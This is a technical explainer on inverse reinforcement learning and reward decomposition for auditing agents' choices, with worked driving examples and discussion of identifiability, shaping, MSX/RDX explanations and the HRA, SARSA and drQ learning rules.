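# Interpretable inverse reinforcement learning through reward decomposition, and its use in auditing agents' decisions

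## Rewards, inverse reinforcement learning and what it means to explain a choice

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of methods for inferring, from the behaviour of a person or machine, the reward that the person or machine seems to be pursuing. Reward decomposition writes a reward as a sum of separately meaningful parts, such as speed, fuel and safety, so that an observer can read a choice as a trade-off among them. Used together, they give anyone checking a decision-maker whose reasons are not visible a list of its apparent goals and a figure for how much each goal counted in a particular decision.

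### A car behind a lorry

Both techniques belong to reinforcement learning, in which a decision-maker (the agent) moves through a sequence of situations (states). In each state the agent takes an action, receives a number (the reward) and arrives in a new state. A reward function is the rule that assigns a reward to each state and action. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions.

For example, a driver stuck behind a slow lorry can stay there or overtake. We assume the drive ends after two moves, to keep the sums short. Each move earns points for progress and loses points for fuel use and collision risk.

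| | Progress | Fuel | Risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay, first move | 2 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Stay, second move | 2 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Pull out, first move | 2 | −2 | −1 | −1 |
| Pull out, second move | 6 | −2 | 0 | 4 |

Pulling out earns less than staying on the first move but more on the second. How much the second reward counts depends on the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that reduces rewards more the later they arrive. With γ = 0.9, pulling out is worth −1 + 0.9 × 4 = 2.6 and staying is worth 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9. These totals are Q-values. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) defines the Q-value of an action as the total reward an agent can expect if it takes that action now and follows a given policy afterwards. Here, the policy is to keep the car in whichever lane it is in.

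If γ drops to 0.5, the order reverses, and pulling out has a Q-value of 1.0 while staying has 1.5. The driver is less patient, but the rewards in the table are the same. A Q-value therefore combines what the agent values with how far ahead it looks and what it will do next. This matters when someone offers Q-values as reasons for a choice.

### Inferring a reward from behaviour

Ordinarily a designer supplies the reward and a computer searches for a good policy. IRL instead starts from the behaviour of a demonstrator, the person or system whose behaviour the analyst wants to explain, and looks for a reward under which that behaviour makes sense. Infinitely many rewards could explain the same behaviour, as *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) notes, so every IRL method has to add assumptions that rule some of them out.

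Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of features that the analyst has listed in advance:

$$R(s) = w_1\phi_1(s) + w_2\phi_2(s) + \dots + w_k\phi_k(s)$$

Each φ is a number between 0 and 1 that describes a feature of the state, such as whether the car is in the right-hand lane. Each weight w is how much the driver values that feature. The two researchers chose driving as their example because they could both drive but did not believe they could write down the weights for driving well.

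Because the reward is a weighted sum of features, the long-run value of a policy depends only on how much of each feature it collects over time, with later amounts discounted. An apprentice that collects the same amounts as the expert therefore earns the same reward, whatever the true weights are. To train such an apprentice, the algorithm starts from an arbitrary policy. It then repeatedly finds the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin, trains a new policy on those weights, and adds it to the set. It stops when no choice of weights gives the expert more than a tiny lead.

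The method needs recorded trajectories (the sequences of states the expert passed through), a list of features, and a model or simulator of the environment in which to train the trial policies. The number of trajectories that guarantees success grows a little faster than the number of features, but in practice it can be small. In a highway simulator with 15 features, Abbeel and Ng used two minutes of driving for each of five styles, all driven by one of them. For the careful style, the algorithm gave collisions a weight of −0.077 and the right-hand lane a weight of +0.032, about four times that of either other lane. For the style in which the driver was meant to hit as many cars as possible, it gave collisions a weight of +0.234.

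Real demonstrators are less consistent than this, and sometimes no reward makes their behaviour the best available. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, handled such noise by giving every possible trajectory ζ a probability:

$$P(\zeta \mid \theta) = \frac{e^{\,\theta^\top f_\zeta}}{Z(\theta)}$$

Here f lists how much of each feature the trajectory collects, θ holds the weights (like w above), and their product is the trajectory's total reward. Z is the sum of the numerator over all possible trajectories, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Two trajectories with equal reward are equally likely, and each extra point of reward multiplies the probability by e, about 2.7. In the lorry example, the undiscounted totals are 3 for pulling out and 2 for staying, so the model gives pulling out a probability of about 73%. The model is called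 "maximum entropy" because it is the most random of all the probability distributions that reproduce the demonstrator's average feature totals, and so adds no preference that those totals do not require. To fit the weights, a computer raises the weight of any feature that the demonstrator collects more of than the model predicts, lowers the weight of any feature that the demonstrator collects less of, and stops when the predicted totals match the demonstrator's.

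That formula applies when each action has only one possible result. When results are random, *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) multiplies the numerator by the probability that the environment produces the trajectory's transitions. Ziebart and colleagues had used nearly the same expression, but as an approximation that holds if randomness has little effect on how people behave.

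Like the earlier method, this one needs trajectories, features and knowledge of which action leads where. Ziebart and colleagues used GPS traces from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles, and a road map of over 300,000 segments. They described each route with 22 counts, such as miles of motorway and number of hard left turns. On trips withheld from training, the model's most likely route shared 79% of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with 72% for a rule that always predicted the fastest route.

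### Splitting the reward, and where the parts come from

A Q-value ranks an action without giving a reason for the rank. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, give the case of a racing game in which the agent swerves: the number alone leaves open whether it swerved to get closer to the goal or to miss an obstacle. Their remedy is to keep the types of reward, or components, apart throughout:

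$$R(s,a) = \sum_c R_c(s,a) \qquad\text{and}\qquad Q^\pi(s,a) = \sum_c Q^\pi_c(s,a)$$

The second equation follows from the first, because the expected total of a sum is the sum of the expected totals. It holds only if every component Q-value assumes the same future policy π. With γ back at 0.9, pulling out from behind the lorry splits into 7.4 for progress, −3.8 for fuel and −1.0 for risk, which add up to the 2.6 found earlier. Staying splits into 3.8, −1.9 and 0. Progress favours pulling out by 3.6 points, and fuel and risk together oppose it by 2.9. (Subtracting one action's components from the other's in this way yields a reward difference explanation, or RDX; the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the drawbacks, here progress alone, is the core of a minimal sufficient explanation, or MSX.)

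A reward of the kind Abbeel and Ng use is already a sum of components, each a weight times a feature. A component's Q-value is its weight times the discounted amount of that feature the agent will go on to collect. This structure makes IRL and reward decomposition easy to combine. However, the two equations don't specify where the components come from, and the meaning of a bar labelled "risk" depends on their source.

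In the simplest case, the designer writes the reward components, so nobody has to infer the reward from behaviour. In *Explaining Deep Adaptive Programs via Reward Decomposition*, Erwig, Fern and colleagues built a small grid world where an agent gathers fruit and can be killed by lightning. The programmer tagged every reward with one of nine types, one for lightning and one for each place where fruit grows. The lightning label is correct by definition, because the program gives that penalty only for lightning.

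For the taxi drivers, people named the reward components beforehand and IRL learned the weights. The label "hard left" therefore means a hard left turn, but its weight is an estimate. If a motive is missing from the list, IRL can only attribute its effects to the listed components. For example, if avoiding the sun is not listed, a driver who keeps to the right-hand lane to stay in the shade will be modeled as preferring that lane.

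An analyst may also start from a learned reward that is a single opaque score, such as the output of a neural network, split it into parts with an algorithm, and then name each part by looking at what activates it. In that case the name is also a guess, since a part named "caution" might respond to wet roads but to nothing else that a cautious driver cares about. All of these methods produce the same sort of bar chart, and a reader who sees only the chart cannot tell which method produced it.

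### Whose choice?

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) and gave IRL two uses, acquiring skilled behaviour and finding out what reward a natural system is optimising. The second use concerns the demonstrator, while the first produces a new agent trained on the learned reward. A chart of the new agent's Q-values explains that agent's choices. Applying the explanation to the demonstrator requires the further claim that the learned reward also motivated the demonstrator. Abbeel and Ng do not make this claim. They guarantee that the apprentice performs about as well as the expert under the expert's own reward function, but they state that the algorithm may not recover that function.

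Suppose a driver stays behind the lorry because she has not noticed that the next lane is clear. An IRL method that assumes she has full knowledge of the road will infer that she dislikes risk or cares a great deal about fuel. An agent trained on that reward would copy her well enough on the same stretch of road, but the reward would give the wrong explanation for her choice. In *Inverse Decision Modeling*, Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2021) object on roughly these grounds to most earlier IRL, which treats demonstrators as ideal or nearly so and uses the reward chiefly as a means to imitation. They argue that a reward function alone cannot show how aggressive or flexible a clinician is, and they propose estimating biased beliefs and limited attention to information alongside it.

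### Plausible and faithful explanations

An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it correctly reports what it claims to report. Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022) caution in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* against after-the-fact explanations that are merely plausible, because they may increase people's trust in an agent without being based on how the agent decides.

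Faithfulness also depends on what one checks the explanation against. *Faithful Action-unit Causal Reasoning for Counterfactually Faithful Emotion Explanations* (Huynh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example from a different subject, the recognition of emotion in faces. The researchers gave a model a diagram of which facial movements cause which emotions and trained it to reason accordingly. On one task, this raised the model's agreement with the diagram from 0.50 to 0.84. But the diagram was partly wrong, and the model's agreement with the movements actually present in the faces stayed at 0.24. It rose to 0.59 only when the researchers supplied a verified diagram.

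For decomposed rewards it helps to ask about four properties separately.

A decomposition is *complete* if its components add up to the whole score. A chart for the lorry that left out risk would be incomplete, because its bars for pulling out would add up to 3.6 instead of 2.6.

An explanation is *operative* if the agent's choice depends on the numbers shown. An agent that adds up its component Q-values and takes the action with the largest sum meets this condition, which is why *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) counts reward decomposition among the methods built into an agent's decision model. The condition is not met when an analyst fits a second, simpler model to an opaque agent and charts that model instead. Milani and colleagues observe that such an explanation describes the approximation and not the original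 policy.

A chart is *accurate* if each component's value equals the reward of that type the agent will go on to collect. Juozapaitis and colleagues found that an existing learning method, HRA, fails this test because it estimates each component as though the agent would pursue only that component from then on. In the lorry example, the progress figure would be based on a fast drive and the fuel figure on a slow one, and no single drive could achieve both. HRA's charts are complete and operative, since the components add up to the score by which the agent chooses, but the amounts in them are wrong.

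Finally, a learned reward is *true to the source* if it matches the aims that produced the demonstrator's behaviour. In one of Abbeel and Ng's five driving styles, the demonstrator drove off the road on the right and came back only to hit cars in the right-hand lane. The demonstrator spent 71% of the time off the road and the learned driver 73%, yet the learned weight on the right-hand lane (0.059) is slightly higher than the weight on the verge (0.056). The imitation works because the algorithm also gave weights to the distance of the nearest car, but anyone who read the lane weights as a list of preferences would get the order wrong.

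### What an auditor wants to do

An auditor's three jobs are to predict the agent's next choice, to find faults in how it chooses, and to trace each fault to a cause that someone can correct. The taxi model predicts routes fairly well. For prediction, it hardly matters whether drivers dislike hard left turns or something that usually accompanies them, at least until the city changes its junctions. Finding a fault takes more than accurate prediction, because a bar can reveal a bad trade-off only if the agent used the value it shows when choosing. Juozapaitis and colleagues list finding "bugs" in an agent's preferences among the uses of their method, and their agents meet this condition because they choose by the values displayed.

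Tracing the cause of a bad decision is harder. Suppose the car pulls out into the path of a motorcycle and the chart shows almost nothing under risk. The bar is a weight multiplied by an expected amount, so it could be short because the designer set the penalty too low, because the agent learned from too few near misses and so expects almost no collisions, or because the camera never picked up the motorcycle. These faults need different repairs, but the chart doesn't show which one occurred. Milani and colleagues accept that reward-based explanations may help lay people understand an agent, but think engineers need further steps before they can act on them. They suggest linking each component's estimate to the training experiences that shaped it, so that an engineer could see which experiences to remove.

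## Why observed behaviour does not fix one decomposition

Observed behaviour does not determine an agent's total reward, because many reward functions lead to the same choices. It also does not determine how that total splits into components. Even an analyst who knew the total exactly could shift reward between components without changing the agent's behaviour. The two problems need separate treatment because most remedies for an uncertain total do not make the split any less uncertain.

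### Different totals, same behaviour

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number multiplies every Q-value by that number, so the ranking of actions stays the same. Potential-based shaping is a less obvious change. Give each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and add a term to the reward for each move from s to the next state s′:

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

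The agent now earns a bonus for entering a state with a high potential and pays it back on leaving. Along a trajectory that starts in s₀, the added terms come to

$$[\gamma\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)] + \gamma[\gamma\Phi(s_2)-\Phi(s_1)] + \dots = -\Phi(s_0)$$

Every later potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and discounting shrinks the leftover term at the far end to nothing. The total therefore falls by the potential of the starting state, whatever the agent does along the way:

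$$Q'(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \Phi(s)$$

All the actions in a state lose the same amount, so the best action and the gaps between actions don't change. We can see this in the lorry example with γ at 0.9 and a potential of 2 behind the lorry, 5 in the overtaking lane and 0 once the drive is over.

| | First move | Second move | Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay, original reward | 1 | 1 | 1.9 |
| Pull out, original reward | −1 | 4 | 2.6 |
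| Stay, shaped reward | 0.8 | −1 | −0.1 |
| Pull out, shaped reward | 1.5 | −1 | 0.6 |

Pulling out scores 0.7 points higher under both the original reward and the shaped one. But the original reward penalises the driver for pulling out and then rewards her in the overtaking lane, while the shaped reward gives her the gain first and the penalty later. Anyone who read the per-step figures as her preferences would therefore draw opposite conclusions about the same driver, depending on which reward they used.

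Single reward bars are also unreliable. Shaping the risk component alone could change its bars from −1 for pulling out and 0 for staying to 4 and 5. The sign of a bar therefore means little when the reward is learned. Shaping does not change the reward difference explanation (RDX) or the minimal sufficient explanation (MSX), because both use only the differences between actions.

Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that shaping preserves the best policies in any environment. Skalse and Abate (2024) later showed in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that two reward functions rank all policies identically exactly when one can be turned into the other by rescaling, shaping, and moving reward between an action's possible results without changing the action's average reward.

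How much an analyst can recover depends on the demonstrator. If she always takes the best action, the data show which action is best but not by how much. Raising the reward for the overtaking lane from 4 to 40 would not change her behaviour. A demonstrator who is somewhat random, as in the maximum-entropy model, reveals more, because she takes a slightly worse action more often than a much worse one. Skalse and Abate prove that her behaviour determines the reward up to shaping and the averaging change. It also determines the scale if the analyst knows how random she is.

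In this model, the margin can be calculated directly from choice frequencies. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) shows that the logarithm of the ratio between two actions' probabilities equals the difference between their Q-values, which here include a bonus for randomness. If a driver pulls out 73% of the time, the margin is ln(0.73/0.27), or about one point. This margin is the sum of the RDX, but the choice frequencies do not determine how it divides among progress, fuel and risk.

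Skalse and Abate also give a way to compare two learned rewards that may differ only by shaping. For any chosen policy, the method computes the value V of each state (the total future reward from there) and replaces each reward R with R − V(s) + γV(s′), averaged over next states if results are random. Under the policy of keeping to the current lane, the original reward for pulling out becomes −1 − 1.9 + 3.6 = 0.7, and the shaped reward becomes 1.5 + 0.1 − 0.9 = 0.7. Every other entry becomes 0 in both versions. An auditor should run this check before concluding that two reward maps that look unrelated reflect different aims.

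Skalse and Abate consider the ambiguity harmless for the common models of behaviour as long as the analyst uses the learned reward only in the environment where it was learned. They find no such guarantee for a new environment. Many IRL methods define the reward as a function of state and action only, so any shaping in it has to use the average potential of the states that each action led to in the original environment. If actions lead to different states in the new environment, the shaping terms no longer cancel.

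### Moving points between components

Now suppose two analysts know an agent's total reward but split it differently. The agent makes a single choice between actions A and B.

| | Speed | Safety | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, first analyst | 6 | −2 | 4 |
| B, first analyst | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| A, second analyst | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| B, second analyst | 1 | 2 | 3 |

According to the first analyst, A wins because its 5-point advantage in speed outweighs its 4-point disadvantage in safety. The second analyst moves 5 of A's points from speed to safety. The agent still picks A by 4 to 3, but the two actions now score the same on speed, so A seems to win because it is safer. An auditor looking for reckless agents would flag this agent based on the first chart but pass it based on the second.

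Both charts are complete and, if the agent chooses by the sum of the components, operative. Both are even accurate, given each analyst's definition of "speed" and "safety". The charts disagree about what those words mean, and no record of the agent's choices can settle that, because its choices depend only on the sum. For any function g of state and action,

$$R_{\text{speed}} + R_{\text{safety}} = (R_{\text{speed}} - g) + (R_{\text{safety}} + g)$$

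With shaping, the analyst can choose one number per state. Splitting the reward into components lets the analyst choose one number for every combination of state and action, and with ten components there are nine such functions to choose. The RDX and MSX both depend on this choice, since changing the split changed the RDX from +5 and −4 to 0 and +1, and the MSX from speed to safety.

A designer who writes the reward components avoids this ambiguity, but it arises whenever someone splits a learned score into components afterwards, as in IR3, a method that reconstructs the reward behind a language model.

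### What can narrow the choice

One remedy is to let each component depend only on its own features. For example, speed may depend only on how fast the car is going, and safety only on its distance from the car in front. Action A is fast and close, and B is slow and distant. With only these two actions, the rule does not help, because "fast" and "close" always occur together and 5 points can move from one to the other without changing A's total. Adding an action C that is fast and distant separates the two features. C totals 6 + 2 = 8 under the first analyst's figures, so the agent should prefer it to A, but only 1 + 2 = 3 under the second analyst's, so the agent should prefer A. A single observed choice between A and C therefore rules out one analyst's figures.

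If the speed component can depend only on speed and the safety component only on distance, a known total reward fixes both components up to a constant, provided every combination of speed and distance occurs. Moving that constant between the components affects no comparison. However, the analyst has to assign the features correctly. A crash at high speed does more harm, so part of the true safety score depends on speed, and this rule would put that part in the speed component.

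Sparsity, a preference for decompositions in which most components are zero, is a weaker guide. The sparsest decomposition for the choice between A and B assigns the whole score to one component, 4 for A and 3 for B. It fits the choice equally well whether that component is labelled "speed" or "safety", and it hides the trade-off the auditor wanted to see. Sparsity helps only when something else ties the components to features.

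Demonstrations under several dynamics (the rules for which action leads where) can reduce ambiguity about the total reward. Skalse and Abate credit this result to Cao and colleagues (2021), who studied rewards that depend only on state and action. If a city changes its junctions, for example, a shaping term fitted to the old map is wrong for the new one, so two rewards that predicted the same routes before now predict different ones. This does not directly help identify how the total splits into components, because the two components still add up to the same total in every city. New environments help with the split only by producing combinations like action C, and only if each component has its own features.

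Kang describes how economists who study choices over time instead fix the reward of one action in each state beforehand. In John Rust's model of bus maintenance, that action is replacing the engine, and its cost is part of the model. With one reward fixed in every state, no potential can be added to the rewards, and the choice probabilities, dynamics and discount factor determine all the others. If the fixed value is only a convention, such as zero for staying in lane, the other rewards are relative to it.

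Adversarial IRL, which Fu and colleagues introduced in 2017, tries to learn which part of a score is reward and which part is shaping. A policy generates trajectories, and a classifier tries to distinguish its moves from the expert's. The classifier gives each move a score of the form

$$f(s,s') = g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s)$$

Here g is meant to become the reward, and h is meant to absorb the shaping. Training alternates between improving the classifier and improving the policy. At the ideal end point the policy matches the expert, the classifier can only guess, and f equals the logarithm of the probability with which the expert takes the action. Kang proves that g then equals the true reward plus a constant, but only under strict conditions:

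- The true reward depends only on the state, as do g and h. If g may also depend on the action, it can absorb any potential and the ambiguity returns in full.
- Each action has one possible result. With random results, the classifier scores the state that happened to follow, whereas the expert chose by the average over all the states that might have followed. Later versions put that average into the score, but they still need dynamics varied enough to rule out other potentials.
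- The states are connected. Two states count as linked if some third state leads to both, and chains of such links must join all the states. Every state must also be reachable in one move from some state.
- Training reaches the ideal end point exactly.

The two-move drive behind the lorry fails the first condition because its rewards depend on the action. It also fails the third, because no move leads back to the start and no state leads both to the overtaking lane and to the end of the drive. Even when all the conditions hold, the method recovers only the total reward. It can separate that total from shaping, but it cannot divide it into terms for speed and safety.

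### A method that claims a unique split

In *Transferable-Reward Decomposition for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Jang and Park claim that their method returns a unique pair of rewards, one for the primary goal and a residual that holds everything else. They want what is learned to be reusable. For example, a robot arm that has learned to reach a target without hitting obstacles should keep avoiding obstacles when given a new target.

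The method uses IRL to estimate the total reward, selects a primary reward from a set of candidates that the analyst supplies, and subtracts it from the total. In a grid world with three rewarded goals, the researchers named one goal as primary, and the residual identified the other two. In a simulated arm task, they reused the residual after moving the target and the obstacles. The arm reached the target without a collision in 43.8% of trials, compared with 7.8% for a baseline that combined IRL with regression. In the original layout, the figures were closer, at 50.9% and 41.3%.

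*Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition* (Jang, Song and Park, 2023), a fuller version, states the selection rule more plainly. Among the candidates, the method looks for the task reward whose policy is closest to the policy for the total reward. The task reward therefore accounts for as much of the behaviour as it can, and the residual accounts for the rest.

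In the main test, a simulated tray had to carry an object to a goal without letting it tilt more than 15 degrees. The researchers supplied 32 demonstrations and defined the task reward by two features, the positions of the tray and the goal. They tried the learned residual in 6,000 new set-ups with three kinds of object, and success rates reached 89.1%. In separate reaching tasks, where they knew the true split, the inferred residual had almost no correlation with the true task reward and followed the true constraint more closely than the rival methods did. This is good evidence that the method can find a constraint, at least when the demonstrator is a program trained on exactly one task reward and one constraint.

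The primary reward and the residual are unique only after the analyst has decided which goal is primary and which features its reward may use. Jang and colleagues say that they chose those features by hand. Suppose the analyst applies the rule to actions A and B, with speed as the primary goal and no limit on the points the speed reward may give each action. The speed reward that best reproduces the agent's behaviour then favours A by one point, which is the whole margin in the total. The residual is therefore equal for both actions, and the 4-point loss of safety disappears from the chart. If safety is the primary goal instead, the safety reward favours A by the whole point.

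The decomposition works in the tray task because the tray's position cannot explain why the object on it stays upright, so the tilt limit has to go into the residual. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists a further assumption, that the total reward is the sum of the task reward and the residual. The method estimates this total with maximum-entropy IRL, which cannot distinguish between rewards that differ only by potential-based shaping. Any potential that the task features cannot express will therefore end up in the residual.

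### Demonstrators who make mistakes

We have assumed so far that the analyst knows how the demonstrator turns aims into actions, whether perfectly or with some randomness. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They describe a person as a reward function and a planner, where the planner is the process that turns the reward into behaviour, including all the person's biases. The analyst must infer both from behaviour alone.

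Without assumptions about the planner, any reward fits any behaviour, because some planner would produce that behaviour from it. A driver who always stays behind the lorry may dislike risk and plan well, may love risk and systematically choose whatever serves her worst, or may want nothing and act from habit. All three accounts predict the same moves on this road and on any other, so watching her drive elsewhere does not help. Someone who acts on the inferred reward cannot rule out a loss at least half as large as the worst possible one.

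Preferring the simplest account does not solve the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward together, and they find that it favours the wrong answers. Two wrong accounts are about as short as any account can be. In one, the planner ignores its reward and outputs the observed behaviour. In the other, the reward is 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else, and the planner takes the largest immediate reward. A third wrong account reverses both signs of the true one, so that the person has the opposite aims and pursues them backwards. It is about as short as the true account, but it would flip every bar on the auditor's chart.

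Only part of this argument is proved; the rest is judgement. The result depends on the programming language, since one could invent a language in which the true account is very short. The two authors answer that any reasonable language can express the few operations their proof needs. Their claim that the true account is longer than the empty ones is a conjecture, supported by the amount of detail in human biases. For example, a sensible account would have to explain why an irrelevant number shifts the price people will pay for chocolate more than the price they will pay for wine.

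People often agree when they judge one another's aims. Armstrong and Mindermann take this as evidence that people share assumptions about what counts as a sensible aim or an ordinary mistake, and they suggest building a few such assumptions into IRL. They are more doubtful about treating biases as efficient shortcuts that evolution tuned to an earlier environment, because that would make human goals roughly the same as evolution's.

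Other researchers put known biases into the model of the demonstrator. Skalse and Abate cite Evans and colleagues, who modelled people's tendency to overweight the near future, and Chan and colleagues (2021), who tested many models from psychology. Chan and colleagues found that a wrong model can cause large errors in the inferred reward and that a more realistic model reduces these errors. Shah and colleagues (2019) tried to learn the demonstrator's planner from data but met serious practical difficulties.

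These repairs raise the question, posed in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), of how much misspecification has to be removed. Skalse and Abate find that the standard models tolerate some errors, but that even a mild error in the discount factor or the dynamics can badly distort the inferred reward.

In the lorry example, assuming the wrong discount factor leads the analyst to infer a false motive. A driver with a discount factor of 0.5 stays behind the lorry, as calculated earlier, but an analyst who assumes 0.9 expects her to pull out. To explain why she doesn't, the analyst has to lower the reward for the overtaking lane from 4 to about 3.2 or less. If the values for progress and fuel are already settled, the analyst has to attribute the reduction to risk, and the chart then makes an impatient driver look cautious.

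An auditor of a trained agent can know more about how it makes decisions than an observer of people can know about theirs. If the agent's code shows that it adds up its Q-values and takes the action with the largest sum, the auditor knows the planner and the discount factor, and can rule out the explanation that the agent minimises a reward with the signs reversed. Even then, the auditor cannot tell whether the agent chose A for speed or for safety unless the code also keeps separate values for each.

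## Cliffworld and Lunar Lander: explaining an agent's choice by types of reward

In 2019, Juozapaitis and colleagues introduced reward decomposition as a general way to explain an agent's choices. Their method involves no IRL, because designers wrote every reward component. The labels on the bars are therefore correct by definition, but whether the numbers are right depends on how the agent learns.

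Erwig and colleagues, from the same group, had already defined the reward difference explanation (RDX) and a simpler minimal sufficient explanation (MSX) that listed only an action's advantages. The 2019 paper extended the MSX to include drawbacks, and added a learning rule with a convergence proof and two case studies meant for people who train such agents.

### From a bar chart to a short list of reasons

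The RDX for preferring action a₁ to action a₂ in state s has one entry per component:

$$\Delta_c(s,a_1,a_2) = Q_c(s,a_1) - Q_c(s,a_2)$$

This becomes hard to read when there are many components. OpenAI's agent for the video game Dota 2, for example, learned from more than ten types of reward. The MSX shortens the list in four steps:

$$d = \sum_{c:\,\Delta_c<0} |\Delta_c| \qquad\qquad \text{MSX}^+ = \text{smallest set } M \text{ of advantages with } \sum_{c\in M}\Delta_c > d$$

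$$v = \sum_{c\in \text{MSX}^+}\Delta_c - \min_{c\in \text{MSX}^+}\Delta_c \qquad\qquad \text{MSX}^- = \text{smallest set } M \text{ of drawbacks with } \sum_{c\in M}|\Delta_c| > v$$

Suppose the differences are +8, +5, +1, −6 and −3.

1. The total disadvantage d is 6 + 3 = 9.
2. The advantage of 8 does not exceed 9 by itself, but 8 + 5 = 13 does, so the positive reasons are {8, 5}.
3. Without the smaller of those two, 8 points remain. This is v, the "just-insufficient advantage".
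4. The drawback of 6 does not exceed 8, but 6 + 3 = 9 does, so the negative reasons are {6, 3}.

The agent chooses a₁ because of the components worth 8 and 5. Both are needed, because the two drawbacks together would outweigh the 8 alone. The explanation leaves out only the +1. If several sets are equally small, the rule selects the one with the largest total.

Explanations can often leave out even more components. In the fruit-gathering world of Erwig and colleagues, which had nine components, a single advantage was enough to outweigh all the drawbacks for the vast majority of action pairs. When the agent preferred right to left, for instance, one fruit contributed 0.14 and the drawbacks totaled about 0.12.

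The MSX can leave out the component an auditor most wants to see. For the driver behind the lorry, the differences are +3.6 for progress, −1.9 for fuel and −1.0 for risk. Progress alone outweighs both drawbacks together, so removing it leaves v = 0. Either drawback is enough to exceed 0, so the larger one, fuel, is chosen, and the MSX includes progress and fuel but omits risk. The MSX also depends on how finely the designer divided the reward. If the +8 had been two components of +4 each, the explanation would have to include three advantages, because 5 + 4 only equals the disadvantage of 9. An auditor who cares about a particular component should read the full RDX.

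### Three ways to learn the bars

A component's Q-value is a forecast, so it has to assume some future behaviour. Juozapaitis and colleagues compared three learning rules that make different assumptions. In all three, the agent takes an action in state s, receives a reward r for each component c and arrives in state s′. The rule then moves each component's estimate part of the way towards a target:

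$$r_c + \gamma\, Q_c(s', a')$$

The rules differ only in the next action a′.

- The hybrid reward architecture (HRA) chooses a different a′ for each component, namely the action with the highest Q-value for that component alone.
- Decomposed SARSA uses the action the agent really takes next. During training this is sometimes a random action, because the agent has to explore.
- Decomposed reward Q-learning (drQ) adds up the components, finds the action with the highest total and uses that action for every component.

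*Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) describes a situation in which the difference matters. The figures here are ours. An agent stands between two fruits, worth 10 points on the left and 8 on the right. Eating either one ends the game, but the agent can also wait. If γ is 0.9 and decomposed SARSA explores at random 10% of the time, the three rules give waiting the following values.

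| | Left fruit | Right fruit | Total for waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRA | 9.0 | 7.2 | 16.2 |
| Decomposed SARSA | 8.7 | 0.2 | 8.9 |
| drQ | 9.0 | 0 | 9.0 |

Eating the left fruit at once is worth 10 under every rule. An HRA agent still waits, because HRA values each fruit as though the agent will eat that one next. The sums are the same on the next turn, so the agent waits forever and eats nothing. Laroche and colleagues call such a state an attractor. HRA adds up each component's maximum when it should take the maximum of the sum, which can make the result too high but never too low. The error is largest where the components favour different actions, which are the trade-offs an explanation is supposed to show.

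Decomposed SARSA chooses correctly here but gives the fruit on the right a small value, because an exploring agent occasionally eats it by accident. Designers usually switch exploration off after training, so the agent never eats that fruit, and the fruit's bar in the chart shows a reward the agent will not receive. Reducing exploration during training does not solve this, because the chart also needs good estimates for actions the agent does not favour, and the agent learns those by trying them.

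None of the three rules was originally designed for explanation. In *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2003), Russell and Zimdars studied subagents that each report Q-values to a central arbitrator. They showed that using SARSA in every subagent leads to the best overall policy, while separate Q-learning does not. In *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning* (2017), van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues still chose separate Q-learning for HRA to speed up learning, though they state that the summed values generally do not lead to the best policy. Each component usually depends on only a few features of the state, so its value is easier to learn than the total. Their agent scored above human level at the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man.

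In their own fruit-collecting task, the best results came from a variant that computes each component's value as if the agent will move at random from then on. The components add up to a real Q-value because they all assume the same policy, but the agent does not follow that policy. Laroche and colleagues found that this variant performs poorly near danger because its values assume the agent will blunder.

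The third rule, drQ, comes from earlier work by Kok and Vlassis on teams of agents. Juozapaitis and colleagues treated each reward type as a team member and supplied the missing proof that both the total and its components converge. The standard Q-learning proof covers the total, because the drQ updates add up to an ordinary Q-learning update. Convergence is harder to prove for the components because the jointly best action keeps changing early in training, and each change can push a component's estimate further from its correct value. These changes stop after a finite number of updates, and every later update shrinks the error. With probability 1, each component converges to the reward of its type that the optimal policy will collect, so the chart, already complete and operative, also becomes accurate.

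The guarantee requires the agent to try every action in every state infinitely often, with learning rates that shrink neither too fast nor too slowly, and to store its estimates in a table with a separate entry for each state and action. The proof does not cover neural networks, which share parameters across states, so an update for one state alters the estimates for others. Exact ties are also a problem. If a quick, risky route and a slow, safe one have the same total, both are optimal, but their correct bars differ.

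### Cliffworld and the phantom gold

Cliffworld is a small enough grid that the correct bars can be calculated exactly. Its reward has four components: cliffs (−10), gold (+10), a monster (−20) and treasure (+1 for one chest and +15 for another). An episode ends when the agent reaches a cliff, the monster or a chest. The best route skirts a range of cliffs and avoids the monster to reach the larger treasure.

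Juozapaitis and colleagues trained neural-network versions of the three rules. At intervals, they used the known map to compute the true component values of the policy each agent would follow at that point, then measured the error in the agent's estimates. The average error fell to nearly zero for drQ and decomposed SARSA, and both agents learned the best route. HRA's error stayed large, and its agent failed to learn the route.

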